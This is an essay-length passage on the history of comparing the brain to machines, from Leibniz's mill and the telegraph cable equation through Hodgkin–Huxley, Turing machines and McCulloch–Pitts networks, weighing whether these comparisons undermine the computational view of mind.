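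On one reading, the argument is that shapes and motions are the wrong kind of thing to explain a perception. A visitor to a giant version of Pascal's adding machine would see wheels and levers push one another, and would not find a sum anywhere. Yet the wheels and levers fully explain how the machine adds, once the visitor knows which number each position stands for. Failing to see an explanation while looking at the parts therefore does not prove that the parts cannot provide one. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, Cobb compares the mill to a modern complaint about maps of the brain's connections. Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health, said in 2012 that such a map was like a laptop with its top off, which shows what connects to what but not how it works. But engineers do know how laptops work. The visitor needs a theory of what the parts are doing, and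 Cobb asks for such a theory of the brain.

Another reading starts from the unity of perception, which brings many things together in one subject, whereas a machine is only a collection of parts, each with its own state. When the adding machine's six wheels show 407,219, no single wheel represents that number, but the six together do. So a thing with parts can represent something as a whole. The example does not settle the harder question of whether such a thing can also be a single subject with a point of view.

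The mill is hardest to answer as an argument about feeling, which is how many people now use it. A visitor who understood every wheel could explain how the machine recognises a face and still wonder whether it feels anything. (Searle's later Chinese room thought experiment likewise involves looking for understanding inside a machine.) The visitor's doubt is a problem for the claim that consciousness is computation, but much less of one for the claim that thinking is. Leibniz would not have separated consciousness from thinking, because he held that perception and whatever depends on it are equally beyond mechanical explanation. La Mettrie accepted that he could not explain how matter comes to feel, but he did not think it followed that matter cannot feel. He wrote that nobody could explain how matter comes to move either, although it plainly does.

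### Clockwork and reckoning compared

The five questions have different answers for the watch and for the account book.

| | Clockwork | Reckoning |
|---|---|---|
| What did people match with what? | Springs and wheels with organs, and the mainspring with the soul | Sums with conclusions, and the items in a sum with names |
| Did they mean it literally? | They meant mechanical law literally, but rarely the gears | Hobbes did, though he had exact rules only for numbers |
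| What did it let them predict or measure? | Almost nothing about the brain, though Vaucanson learned how pipers blow | Nothing about the brain, but it let engineers build machines that calculate |
| What result told against it? | No experiment, though anatomists found soft tissue and no wheels | None against the general idea, but adding and subtracting names cannot cover all reasoning |
| What survived? | Mechanical law, with electricity and chemistry added | The idea that reasoning is a procedure carried out on symbols |

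Clockwork gives the historical objection less support than hydraulics did. Hardly anyone believed in literal gears, so no experiment was needed to refute them, and the part of the clockwork view that people did believe has not been refuted. The idea that reasoning is reckoning is a more serious problem for the objection, because Hobbes proposed it about three centuries before the first electronic computers and took it from bookkeeping, which was not a new technology even then.

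## The telegraph and the telephone exchange

Once physiologists accepted that nerves work by electricity, the telegraph, which spread from the late 1830s, was the obvious machine to compare them with. *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* quotes the inventor Alfred Smee, who took the comparison literally and wrote in 1850 that animals "really have electro-telegraphic communication" in their nerves. Other writers reversed the comparison and described the telegraph as the nervous system of the country. Unlike fountains and clocks, the telegraph also gave physiologists an equation that they still use.

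### Timing a frog's nerve

Evidence against Smee's claim appeared in the year he made it. In January 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz reported that he had measured how fast a signal travels along a frog's nerve, something his teacher Johannes Müller had doubted was possible.

Helmholtz removed a calf muscle with its nerve attached and set up two electric circuits. One gave the nerve a brief shock. The other ran through a galvanometer, whose needle swings further the longer a current acts on it. A switch closed both circuits at the same moment, and the muscle broke the second one when it contracted, so the needle's swing gave the time between shock and contraction. Much of that time passed in the muscle. To cancel it out, Helmholtz shocked the nerve at one point close to the muscle and at another further away. The difference between the two times was how long the signal took to travel the extra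 distance.

He found delays of 0.0014 to 0.0020 seconds over 50 to 60 millimetres of nerve. These figures imply speeds between 25 metres per second (50 millimetres in 0.0020 seconds) and 43 metres per second (60 millimetres in 0.0014 seconds). Textbooks usually quote an average of about 27. A current in a copper wire would cover the same distance in less than a millionth of a second, so a nerve does not simply conduct electricity as a telegraph wire does.

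The comparison with the telegraph contributed little to this experiment. Naturalists had wondered about the speed of nerve signals since the time when nerves were thought to carry animal spirits, and the French physicist Claude Pouillet had devised the needle method, which was also used to time bullets. The comparison mattered more when Helmholtz tested people. He gave them a weak shock on the skin and asked them to move a hand or their teeth as soon as they felt it, which took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. He described a message that travels to the brain, stays there while the person perceives it and decides to move, and then continues to the muscle. By comparing shocks to the big toe with shocks to the base of the spine, he calculated a signal speed of 62 metres per second, and he estimated that the brain took about a tenth of a second.

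This calculation assumes that the brain takes the same time to respond wherever the shock lands. The astronomer Adolphe Hirsch repeated the experiment and got 34 metres per second, while two Dutch physiologists, Franciscus Donders and Johan de Jaager, got 26, so the human figure was much less certain than the frog's. But psychologists kept the idea of dividing a reaction into stages and timing them by subtraction.

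### One signal, many effects

Helmholtz's best-known use of the telegraph is in his book on hearing, first published in 1863. In the chapter *On the Apprehension of Qualities of Tone*, he proposes that the inner ear contains thousands of tiny structures, each tuned to its own pitch and connected to its own nerve fibre. An anatomist had counted about 4,500 of them, enough for about 50 per semitone. On this theory, a high note sounds different from a low one because it excites different fibres, and no fibre has to carry more than one kind of signal.

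The telegraph showed that one kind of signal can produce many different effects. A wire carries only one kind of current, which varies in strength and direction. Yet depending on the apparatus at the end of the wire, the current can send a dispatch, ring a bell, explode a mine or decompose water. Helmholtz argued that nerves likewise all carry the same kind of signal, which causes movement in a muscle, secretion in a gland, and sensations of light or sound in different parts of the brain. He pointed out that active sensory nerves show exactly the same electrical changes as active motor nerves.

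Cobb presents this passage as a rejection of Müller's law of specific nerve energies, but Helmholtz presents it as an extension of that law. The law states that the kind of sensation depends on the nerve and not on what excites it. Müller had used it to explain why pressing on the eye produces a sensation of light, and Helmholtz applied the same reasoning to differences within a single sense.

This is an analogy in the strict sense, because Helmholtz states which features match. Finding a fibre that carries two kinds of signal would have shown it to be false. Helmholtz thought the signal in a fibre could vary in strength, but in the 1920s Edgar Adrian recorded from single fibres and found that their impulses are all about the same size, and that a stronger stimulus produces more of them per second. Helmholtz's main point survived this correction. It separates what a signal does from what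 it consists of, which the computational view of mind also has to do.

### From the Atlantic cable to the nerve fibre

The equation came from work on a fault in undersea cables. In the early 1850s telegraph operators noticed that sharp signals came out of a long cable late and blurred, and that signals sent in quick succession ran together. Hunt (2004) describes in *Lord Cable* how Michael Faraday traced the fault to capacitance, the ability to store electric charge. A copper wire separated from the sea by a few millimetres of insulation stores a great deal of charge, and no steady current can flow until the cable is charged.

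In 1854 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, analysed the delay of signals in long telegraph cables using Joseph Fourier's equations for heat. A signal spreads along a cable much as a pulse of heat spreads along an iron rod. The delay is proportional to the cable's total resistance and to its total capacitance. Both double when the length doubles, so a cable twice as long has four times the delay. This was bad news for the promoters of an Atlantic cable. Their chief electrician, the former surgeon Wildman Whitehouse, dismissed the law as "a fiction of the schools" before conceding that it was right in theory. The Royal Society printed only an abstract of Thomson's paper and kept the manuscript, which it lists as *Unpublished extract of a letter, 'On the theory of the electric telegraph'*.

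Let *V* be the voltage at distance *x* along the wire at time *t*, *r* the wire's resistance per unit of length, and *c* its capacitance per unit of length. Thomson's equation is then

(1/*r*) ∂²*V*/∂*x*² = *c* ∂*V*/∂*t*

The left side is the net current that flows into a short stretch of wire from the stretches next to it. The right side is the current that charges this stretch. In the text reproduced in Superphysics' *Vortex Atoms*, Thomson assumes that the insulation is perfect, so all of the net current charges the stretch.

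A nerve fibre also has a conducting core, made of salty fluid, inside a thin covering with more conducting fluid outside. The Italian physicist Carlo Matteucci proposed this comparison in 1863, and the physiologist Ludimar Hermann developed it from the 1870s. Early models included a platinum wire in a damp cloth sheath and a hollow grass stem soaked in salt solution. According to *Core conductor theory and cable properties of neurons*, a handbook chapter by Wilfrid Rall, physiologists explicitly recognised the advantage of using cable theory only around 1900. They could not test it properly until the 1930s, when they learned to work with single fibres.

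The important difference is that a nerve's membrane leaks. The equation therefore needs another term:

(1/*r*) ∂²*V*/∂*x*² = *c* ∂*V*/∂*t* + *V*/*m*

Here *V* is the difference between the fibre's voltage and its resting voltage, and *m* is the resistance of the membrane around a unit length of fibre. The new term, *V*/*m*, is the current that leaks out. In lecture slides, Bergevin (2023) compares the axon, the long fibre of a neuron, to a leaky submarine cable.

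Suppose an experimenter holds one point of a very long fibre at voltage *V*₀ and waits until nothing changes any more. The voltage at distance *x* is then

*V* = *V*₀ e^(−*x*/λ), where λ = √(*m*/*r*)

The length constant λ is the distance over which the voltage falls to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its starting value. It is longer if the membrane leaks less current and shorter if the core has more electrical resistance. A fibre four times as thick has a length constant twice as long.

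If the length constant is 1 millimetre, a signal of 100 millivolts falls to 37 millivolts after 1 millimetre, 14 after 2 millimetres and 0.7 after 5 millimetres. After the 50 millimetres of Helmholtz's frog nerve, the fraction left would be about 2 parts in 10²², which is effectively zero. Even with a length constant of 5 millimetres, only 0.005 percent of the signal would reach the end. A brief signal would fade even faster, because it ends before the membrane has fully charged. Yet nerve impulses arrive at full strength even at the end of a fibre a metre long, so a long nerve cannot be a passive wire.

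### How the fibre renews the signal

Early in the twentieth century, Adrian and his teacher Keith Lucas compared the nerve impulse to a flame running along a trail of gunpowder. Each grain burns with its own energy, so the flame is as strong at the end of the trail as at the beginning. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley discovered what supplies the energy in a nerve.

They worked on the giant axon of the squid, which is thick enough to take a wire down the middle. They used the wire to hold a whole stretch of membrane at one voltage and measured the current that crossed it. Rall's chapter notes that experimenters designed this method to eliminate the cable properties. If the voltage is the same all along the fibre, no current flows lengthwise and the left side of the equation is zero.

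They found that when the voltage rises, the membrane lets in sodium ions. Their positive charge raises the voltage further, which lets in still more sodium. After about a millisecond the sodium current shuts off, and potassium ions flow out and bring the voltage back down. During the impulse, some current also spreads along the core to the next stretch of fibre, as it would in a cable. It has to travel only a short way to raise the voltage enough to set off a new full-size impulse.

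Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, expressed this mathematically. In simplified notation, their equation for the fibre is

(1/*r*) ∂²*V*/∂*x*² = *c* ∂*V*/∂*t* + *I*(sodium) + *I*(potassium) + *I*(leak)

Hodgkin and Huxley kept the two terms that Thomson had used for the telegraph, one for the spread along the core and one for the charging of its covering. They replaced the simple leak with three currents. Two are sodium and potassium currents, and further equations describe how these depend on the present and recent voltage. The third is a small constant leak.

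Hodgkin and Huxley then used the equations to predict how fast an impulse travels along the axon. They had taken the constants for the membrane from experiments in which no impulse travelled, so they had not put the speed into the equations. Huxley calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second on a hand-cranked machine, and the speed in the real axon was 21.2.

The UC San Diego course slides *Using Metaphors to Understand the Brain* credit the two men with borrowing the mathematics of signals in wires to model how a neuron generates impulses. This slightly overstates the telegraph's contribution. The borrowed mathematics describes how current spreads along the fibre, while the part of the model that explains how an impulse arises came from experiments on squid.

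In many nerves of frogs and people, a fatty sheath insulates the fibre, which renews the impulse only at small gaps in the sheath, often about a millimetre apart. Telegraph engineers had similarly renewed signals on long land lines with relays, switches in which a weak incoming current closes a circuit with a fresh battery. (Engineers later built computers from telephone relays.) A nerve fibre is thus more like a chain of relays than a single wire. The passive equation is still useful for dendrites, the short branches through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Rall and others used it to work out how much a signal arriving far out on a branch contributes at the cell body.

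### Cajal's grid and his garden

None of this explains how the brain learns. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal raised this problem in an 1894 lecture to the Royal Society, published in French as *La fine structure des centres nerveux*. Arguing against anatomists who believed that nerve fibres form one continuous network, he compared such a network to a grid of telegraph wires to which nobody can add stations or lines. He said it would be rigid, whereas everyone feels that the brain can improve with exercise, especially while it is developing.

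He himself compared the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, to a garden in which the pyramidal cells are like trees that grow more branches and deeper roots when well cultivated. He suggested that mental exercise makes the fibres of the most active regions branch further, strengthening old connections and creating new ones. He had noticed that the side branches of these fibres divide once or twice in a mouse but four or five times in a human, and that they lengthen as the brain grows. He also anticipated the objection that a brain with ever more branches should swell, and answered that cell bodies might shrink or less active regions might become more compact.

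The appeal to a feeling is weak evidence about anatomy. Cajal had much better evidence from the microscope, where he could see fibres in stained tissue end freely next to other cells instead of merging with them. The objection also understates how much telegraph networks changed, because companies kept adding stations and lines. But carrying messages does not make a telegraph network grow new lines, while later research has confirmed that connections in the brain do change with experience.

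### The brain as an exchange

The telephone exchange seemed to offer the flexibility the telegraph lacked, because it can connect a caller to any other line, while a telegraph wire leads to a fixed place. Bergson, in *Matter and Memory* (1896), calls the brain "no more than a kind of central telephonic exchange". He thought the brain differed from the spinal cord only in complexity. In a spinal reflex, an incoming signal goes straight out to a particular muscle. A signal that goes through the brain can lead to any of a large number of movements, or be delayed.

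Bergson criticized the idea that the brain produces thought. He compared the brain to a telephone exchange because an exchange only connects or delays calls and adds nothing to them. He argued that the brain only prepares actions, and that it cannot create a picture of the world because it is itself a small part of that world. The most famous statement of the telephone comparison is therefore an argument against views like the computational view of mind, rather than an earlier version of it.

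Comparing the brain to an exchange also leaves unexplained what chooses the connections. In most exchanges of the 1890s, an operator listened to the caller and plugged in the right cable, just as Descartes's keeper changed the flow of the fountains. Automatic exchanges, which came into use in that decade, needed no operator, but the caller still chose the number.

A switchboard passes on calls unchanged, whereas a neuron may receive signals from thousands of others, and whether it fires depends on how they combine. Cobb adds that a switchboard lacks even simple feedback loops, in which a signal returns to influence its source.

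Psychologists tested the idea more directly. In 1948 Edward Tolman used the telephone switchboard to describe the view of colleagues who explained behaviour by learned connections between stimuli and responses. He and Charles Honzik had published an experiment in 1930 in which rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food. On the eleventh day there was food at the end, and on the twelfth the rats made about as few mistakes as rats that had found food there from the start. They had evidently learned the layout before any reward could strengthen the right connections. Tolman concluded that the brain was more like a map room than a switchboard. Strictly, the result refutes a theory about how connections form. A defender of the switchboard view could say that the rats had formed connections they were not yet using, but would then have to explain how those connections came to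 match the maze.

### Wiring diagrams

The phrase "wiring diagram" came into use at the end of the nineteenth century for plans of telephone exchanges, telegraph systems and houses. *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* traces how it moved into biology. In 1912 a British surgeon compared the nerve supply of a muscle cell to the wiring of a house, and in 1922 the psychologist Leonard Troland called for the "wiring diagram" of the path from the retina to the brain. By 1970 Eric Kandel was using such diagrams for the sea slug's gill-withdrawal reflex. His diagrams showed both actual neurons and a hypothesis about what each connection did.

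In 1986 John White and colleagues published the first complete map of a nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons. Their 340-page paper never uses the wiring metaphor. Neuroscientists have called such maps connectomes since 2005. In 2024 a large consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and researchers now run simulations based on it.

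Each line in a connectome stands for a connection that someone has traced under a microscope, so the diagram is no longer a comparison with anything. It is still unclear how much it explains. The physicist Roland Meyerott argued in 1946 that no wiring diagram could by itself explain how an animal locates an object and acts accordingly, and that researchers would also need a theory of what the parts do. Evidence from the lobster's stomach, whose movements are controlled by about 30 neurons, supports his argument. The same circuit can produce very different behaviours, and different circuits can produce the same one. Human brains also work differently under anaesthesia, even though their physical connections remain in place.

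### Can a comparison fail and leave a working equation?

The second premise of the historical objection is that people gave up each of the earlier comparisons because the brain turned out to work differently. This is only partly true of the telegraph. Nerve signals are far too slow to be currents in a wire, and they do not fade as a passive signal would. But physiologists changed only the part of the telegraph cable equation that was wrong. Hodgkin and Huxley kept the rest, so the comparison was not simply a failure.

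Physiologists could keep the cable equation because nerve fibres have resistance and capacitance. Their membranes store about one microcoulomb of charge per volt on each square centimetre. The equation was never specific to telegraphs. Thomson took it from the theory of heat, and using it for a telegraph cable did not imply that the cable was a hot iron rod.

That last point also helps the critics, because the usefulness of an equation that applies to heat, cables and nerves does not show that a nerve is a telegraph. Computer models of the brain could likewise remain useful long after people had stopped believing that the brain computes. Defenders of the computational view therefore have to show that the brain has the features that make something a computation, as physiologists showed that nerve membranes have capacitance.

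The telephone exchange supports the historical objection better than the telegraph does. People compared the whole brain to an exchange, but the comparison produced no equation, and few scientists now defend it as a theory.

| | Telegraph wire | Telephone exchange | Wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people match with what? | Wires with nerves, and the apparatus at the end with muscles, glands and brain regions | The switchboard with the brain, and lines with nerves | Lines on a plan with connections between neurons |
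| Did they mean it literally? | Smee did, but Helmholtz meant only that the two work in similar ways | Bergson meant the routing literally | At first loosely, but a connectome is a literal map |
| What did it let them predict or measure? | How a signal fades with distance and, with the squid measurements added, how fast an impulse travels | Nothing in numbers | Which neurons can affect each other directly |
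| What result told against it? | Helmholtz's slow signal, and impulses that do not fade | Neurons that combine signals, and rats that learn without reward | Circuits that behave differently with the same wiring |
| What survived? | The cable equation, and the idea that one kind of signal can have many effects | The idea that the brain can route the same signal to different actions | The maps |

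## Turing's universal machine and the brain

People compared the brain to telegraphs and telephone exchanges that were already in use. The universal computer, by contrast, began as mathematics. Alan Turing described it in 1936, before anyone had built one, and modeled it on a clerk working with pencil and paper.

A "computer" was then a person whose job was to calculate by fixed rules, and thousands of them worked in business, government and science. Turing wanted to prove that no general method can decide whether a given formula of logic is provable. Finding a method is enough to show that one exists, but to show that none exists, he had to define exactly what counts as a method. He therefore worked out what a human computer can do by following rules.

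### The clerk's work, step by step

Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, reduces the clerk's work to a few simple operations. The clerk writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book, and a single long strip of squares is enough. There are only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look almost identical. The clerk can take in only a few squares at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. For similar reasons, Turing assumes that only a finite number of the clerk's "states of mind" matter. In one step, the clerk changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may also change state of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the clerk does next.

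Turing also shows that the proof can do without the clerk's state of mind. Suppose that after every step the clerk writes a note explaining how to continue, then goes away and forgets the work. The note and the strip of paper then contain everything needed for the next step.

A Turing machine does this job with a tape instead of paper and a finite number of internal states instead of states of mind. It reads one square of the tape at a time. A table lists, for each state and symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters. With the table below, the machine can add one to any binary number, whose digits from right to left stand for ones, twos, fours, eights and so on.

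| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 1 | 0 | Left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | Stays | Done |
| Carry | Blank | 1 | Stays | Done |

Suppose the tape shows 101**1**, which is eleven (8 + 2 + 1), and the machine starts on the last digit in the carry state. The digit it reads is in bold.

| Tape | State | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 101**1** | Carry | Writes 0 and moves left |
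| 10**1**0 | Carry | Writes 0 and moves left |
| 1**0**00 | Carry | Writes 1 and stays |
| 1**1**00 | Done | Stops, because the table has no line for this state |

The tape now shows 1100, or twelve. The machine needs the third line of its table for numbers such as 111, where the carry runs past the left end. The same three lines work for a number with a million digits. Turing's own machines never stop, and his first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. The rule that a machine stops when its table has no instruction for it to follow comes from the logician Emil Post, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*.

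### A machine that reads descriptions

A table of rules consists of symbols, so someone can write it on a tape. Turing devised a code that turns any table into a whole number. A 3 alone stands for a blank, a 3 followed by 1s for a state, and a 3 followed by 2s for a symbol. The digits 4, 5 and 6 mean move left, move right and stay, and a 7 ends each line. The first line of the table for adding one becomes 3132232431, and the full table becomes 3132232431731323226311731332263117.

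The universal machine starts with such a description on its tape. Next to it, the machine keeps a record of the imitated machine's tape, the square being read and the current state. It looks up the state and symbol in the record, finds the line of the description that begins with this pair, updates the record as the line directs, and repeats. Its own table never changes, however complicated the machine it imitates.

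Turing arrived at the universal machine by first imagining a machine that contains the rules of one other machine. He wrote that the only further step was to think of those rules as "capable of being taken out and exchanged for others".

Turing's universal machine removes a premise of Descartes's argument that no machine could pass for a person. Descartes assumed that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. A universal machine keeps the same parts and gains new abilities when instructions are added to its tape. Descartes could still have asked who would write the instructions, and whether any instructions are good enough for a conversation. Turing's proof does not answer those questions, but it shows that if such instructions exist, a single machine can follow them as well as the instructions for any other task.

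A universal machine can run any algorithm, but some problems have no algorithm. In the same paper Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every description, whether the machine described will go on printing digits for ever. Most infinite sequences of 0s and 1s also have no machine that prints them, because each machine has a whole number as its description and there are more such sequences than whole numbers.

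### Gears, relays and water

The table for adding one does not specify what the tape or the machine is made of. Engineers have since built or designed computing machines from very different materials, including the brass, wires and water of the older comparisons.

Charles Babbage designed two kinds of machine with gears. The Difference Engine, which he began in the 1820s, was to calculate mathematical tables by repeated addition, as de Prony's workers had done, and could do nothing else. In 1834 he began to plan the Analytical Engine, which he never finished. It had a "store" for numbers and a "mill" that operated on them. Punched cards, an idea from the Jacquard loom, controlled the mill, and the engine could skip or repeat cards depending on a result. It could also punch numbers onto cards and read them later, so its memory did not have to fit inside it.

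In his 1937 master's thesis, Claude Shannon showed that engineers can use Boole's algebra of logic to design circuits of relays, the switches that renewed telegraph signals. Two switches one after the other let current through only if both are closed, which corresponds to "and". Two switches side by side let current through if at least one is closed, which corresponds to "or". Shannon used the algebra to design a circuit that adds binary numbers.

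In Berlin in 1938, Konrad Zuse finished the Z1, a programmable calculator made of sliding metal plates that tended to jam. He kept much the same logical design for the Z3, which he finished in 1941, but built it from relays, and it worked. The Z3 read its program from punched film and had no instruction for choosing between two courses of action. In 1998 the computer scientist Raúl Rojas showed that a programmer could get round this by joining the film into a loop and making the machine calculate both alternatives, then cancel the unwanted one by arithmetic.

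Water can compute in two different ways. In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips demonstrated a machine about two metres tall in which coloured water ran through transparent tanks and pipes. The water represented money moving around a national economy. Some of it drained off as taxes, savings and spending on imports, and floats in the tanks opened and closed valves elsewhere. A lecturer could adjust the machine to show how a tax cut would affect national income. The flows obeyed roughly the same equations as the economic theory, so letting the water settle solved the equations.

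Fluid logic, which engineers developed from around 1960, is closer to Shannon's relays. A jet of air or water clings to one wall of a forked channel until a small jet from the side pushes it to the other. One side of the fork stands for 0 and the other for 1. Engineers made logic gates from such channels, and in 1964 the company Univac demonstrated a small digital computer that ran on air.

| Design | Material | Is it universal? |
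|---|---|---|
| Difference Engine | Gears | No, it only adds |
| Analytical Engine | Gears | Yes, given unlimited cards |
| Shannon's adding circuit | Relays | No, it computes one function |
| Z3 | Relays | Yes in principle, given unlimited memory and Rojas's method |
| Phillips machine | Water | No, it solves one set of equations with adjustable settings |
| Fluid logic | Air or water | A gate is not, but engineers could build a universal machine from gates, given unlimited memory |

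So whether a machine is universal depends on how its parts work together, not on the material. Some gear machines are universal and others are not, and the same goes for machines made of relays or fluids.

This bears on the third premise of the historical objection, that nothing relevant sets the computer apart from the earlier machines. Experiments could refute Descartes's theory of the nerves because it required a fluid, and Smee's because it required a current like the one in a wire. The claim that the brain computes does not require silicon, electricity or any other particular physical medium, so it would be just as plausible if engineers stopped using electronic chips.

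But this independence also makes the claim harder to test, because finding out what nerves are made of can't refute it. A theory that allows any material could become as untestable as Haller's nervous fluid. The computational view can be tested only through claims about which computations the brain carries out, and in what steps.

Turing modelled his machine on a clerk doing calculations. Such a clerk is already a person thinking, so the comparison with the mind starts from a case where it is plainly correct. This holds even if, as a critic might say with some justification, Turing took his model from the technology of his day, since offices full of clerks were a modern way of organising work.

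### Logic with neurons

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts extended the comparison to nerve cells in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They knew Turing's work and mentioned his machines, but they had no electronic computer to inspire them. Engineers finished ENIAC, the first general-purpose one, in 1945. That year John von Neumann took an idea from this theory of the brain when he used McCulloch and Pitts's notation for neurons to describe the design of a later computer, the EDVAC.

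McCulloch and Pitts started from the fact that a nerve impulse is all or nothing. Each of their simplified neurons either fires or stays silent at every tick of a shared clock. It fires if the number of active excitatory connections to it reaches its threshold and no inhibitory connection to it is active.

Three such units, each with a threshold of one, can compute "one or the other but not both" for two inputs, A and B.

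- Unit 1 receives excitation from A and inhibition from B, so it fires when only A is active.
- Unit 2 receives excitation from B and inhibition from A, so it fires when only B is active.
- Unit 3 receives excitation from units 1 and 2, so it fires when either of them has fired.

With 1 for active and 0 for silent, the results are as follows.

| A | B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
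| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single unit cannot fire only when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is active, even in later models where each connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. Let the weights of A and B be *a* and *b*, and let the unit fire when its total input reaches a threshold *t*. The unit must not fire when neither input is active, so *t* is greater than 0. It must fire for A alone and for B alone, so *a* and *b* are each at least *t*. Their sum is then at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are active. What a network computes therefore depends on how its units are connected, and it may be something no single unit can compute.

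The output of unit 3 is also the last digit of the sum of two binary digits, A and B. A fourth unit with a threshold of two, which fires only when A and B are both active, supplies the carry. Enough units of this kind can form an adding machine, or a network that computes any other function of a fixed number of on-or-off inputs.

Such a network is still not universal. A network of ten units has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of activity. It could not reliably read a row of 1s followed by a row of 0s and report whether the two rows are equally long. If the row of 1s can have any length from 0 to 1,024, there are 1,025 cases, so at least two must leave the network in the same pattern. When the same row of 0s follows, the network will give the same answer in both cases, even if only one pair of rows is equal. A bigger network has the same problem with longer rows. A Turing machine avoids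 it by going back and forth along its tape and crossing off one symbol from each row at a time.

McCulloch and Pitts said that a network needs a tape, and the means to read and write on it, to match a Turing machine. Later results support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that networks with finitely many units and digital inputs and outputs can compute what finite-state machines can. They match Turing machines only with an unlimited tape or an unlimited supply of units.

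The human brain has a finite number of neurons, some 86 billion, so strictly speaking it is not universal on its own, and neither is a laptop. But a laptop with unlimited extra storage would be universal without a change to its basic design, whereas Pascal's adding machine would still only add. A person with a pencil and an endless supply of paper would also be universal.

The 1943 model is a crude account of real neurons. Neurons share no clock, their membranes vary continuously between impulses, and their connections change with experience. McCulloch and Pitts showed that very simple parts resembling neurons are enough for logic, but their proof could not settle whether the brain uses its neurons in this way.

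### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

Some people try to settle the question quickly by arguing that since a universal machine can compute everything, it must be able to compute whatever the brain does. They often appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the 1930s.

The Church–Turing thesis states that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. A method is effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, and that give the result in a finite number of steps. The thesis isn't a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal idea. Turing wrote that all arguments for it are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

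The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is strong. Church used a completely different method from Turing's, repeated substitution in formulae, to define the functions that people can calculate, yet his definition picks out exactly the same functions. All later attempts have done so too. Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's version unsatisfactory, accepted the thesis after he saw Turing's. He later objected to one step in Turing's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) quotes his complaint that Turing ignores how the mind keeps developing, which might mean that the number of its states has no limit.

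The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can compute by following rules. It does not cover everything that a machine, a brain or a storm might do. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* collects examples of philosophers who overlooked this. Paul and Patricia Churchland, for instance, wrote that Turing's results entail that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. Turing proved a narrower claim, that his universal machine can compute whatever any other Turing machine can. To apply this result to the brain, one must first show that the brain does nothing a Turing machine cannot do.

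Even Searle, who rejects the computational view, wrote that it follows "trivially" from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini reports that he was astonished to read in his own entry on artificial intelligence, in an encyclopedia published in 2006, that if Turing's thesis is correct, then computers can reproduce mental processes.

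The claim that every physical process is computable needs evidence from physics. A careful version, named after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, states that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an open question. Logic alone does not guarantee it, because one can describe a machine that takes half as long over each step as over the one before, even though nobody knows how to build it. If the first step takes a second, the machine completes infinitely many steps within two seconds and can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

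Randomness is a less fanciful problem. Suppose someone watches a radioactive sample forever and writes down 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for each second in which none does. If decay is truly random, the chance that any Turing machine would print the same sequence is zero. But the sample is useless for calculation, because nobody can choose a problem and get the sample to solve it.

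Even if the physical claim is true, and a computer could simulate a brain, it could also simulate a storm, a river or a rock. Weather services simulate storms every day, and nobody concludes that storms are computing. The fact that a brain can be simulated therefore cannot show that thinking is computation.

Defenders of the computational view sometimes answer that a simulated storm does not make anything wet, while a simulated addition produces a real sum. Thinking is often like addition in this way, since a program that simulates a chess player makes real moves that can beat a real opponent. This difference between thinking and weather is relevant, and it shows that a computation can achieve what the player's thinking achieves. But it does not show that the player's brain reaches the move by computation, just as a pocket calculator does not show how people add.

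### Who programs a brain?

Romain Brette accepts what Turing and McCulloch and Pitts proved, but objects to what neuroscientists conclude from it. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from a book published in 2026, he compares the brain to a disorganised pile of transistors. The transistors could compute any computable function if someone wired them appropriately, but the pile is not a computer. Similarly, McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can compute any logical function if someone arranges the connections to suit, but that does not make the brain a computer.

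This objection is correct. McCulloch and Pitts showed that for every logical function, some network computes it. Turing showed that one machine can compute every computable function when given the right description. The first result does not imply the second, just as every lock having a key does not imply that one key opens all locks. Richards and Lillicrap define a computer as machinery that "can in theory" compute any computable function. This definition blurs the difference unless it also states what one is allowed to do to the machinery. *Brains as Computers* makes the same criticism of the word "can".

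Brette argues that a computer can compute anything because a user can give it instructions, whereas nobody gives instructions to a brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that the mind programs the brain, but this requires a mind separate from the brain, which few neuroscientists accept. Some say that evolution is the programmer. Brette replies that programmers write instructions with a goal in mind, whereas natural selection acts on random changes. The genome specifies proteins and constrains how the brain grows, but it doesn't contain a list of connection strengths.

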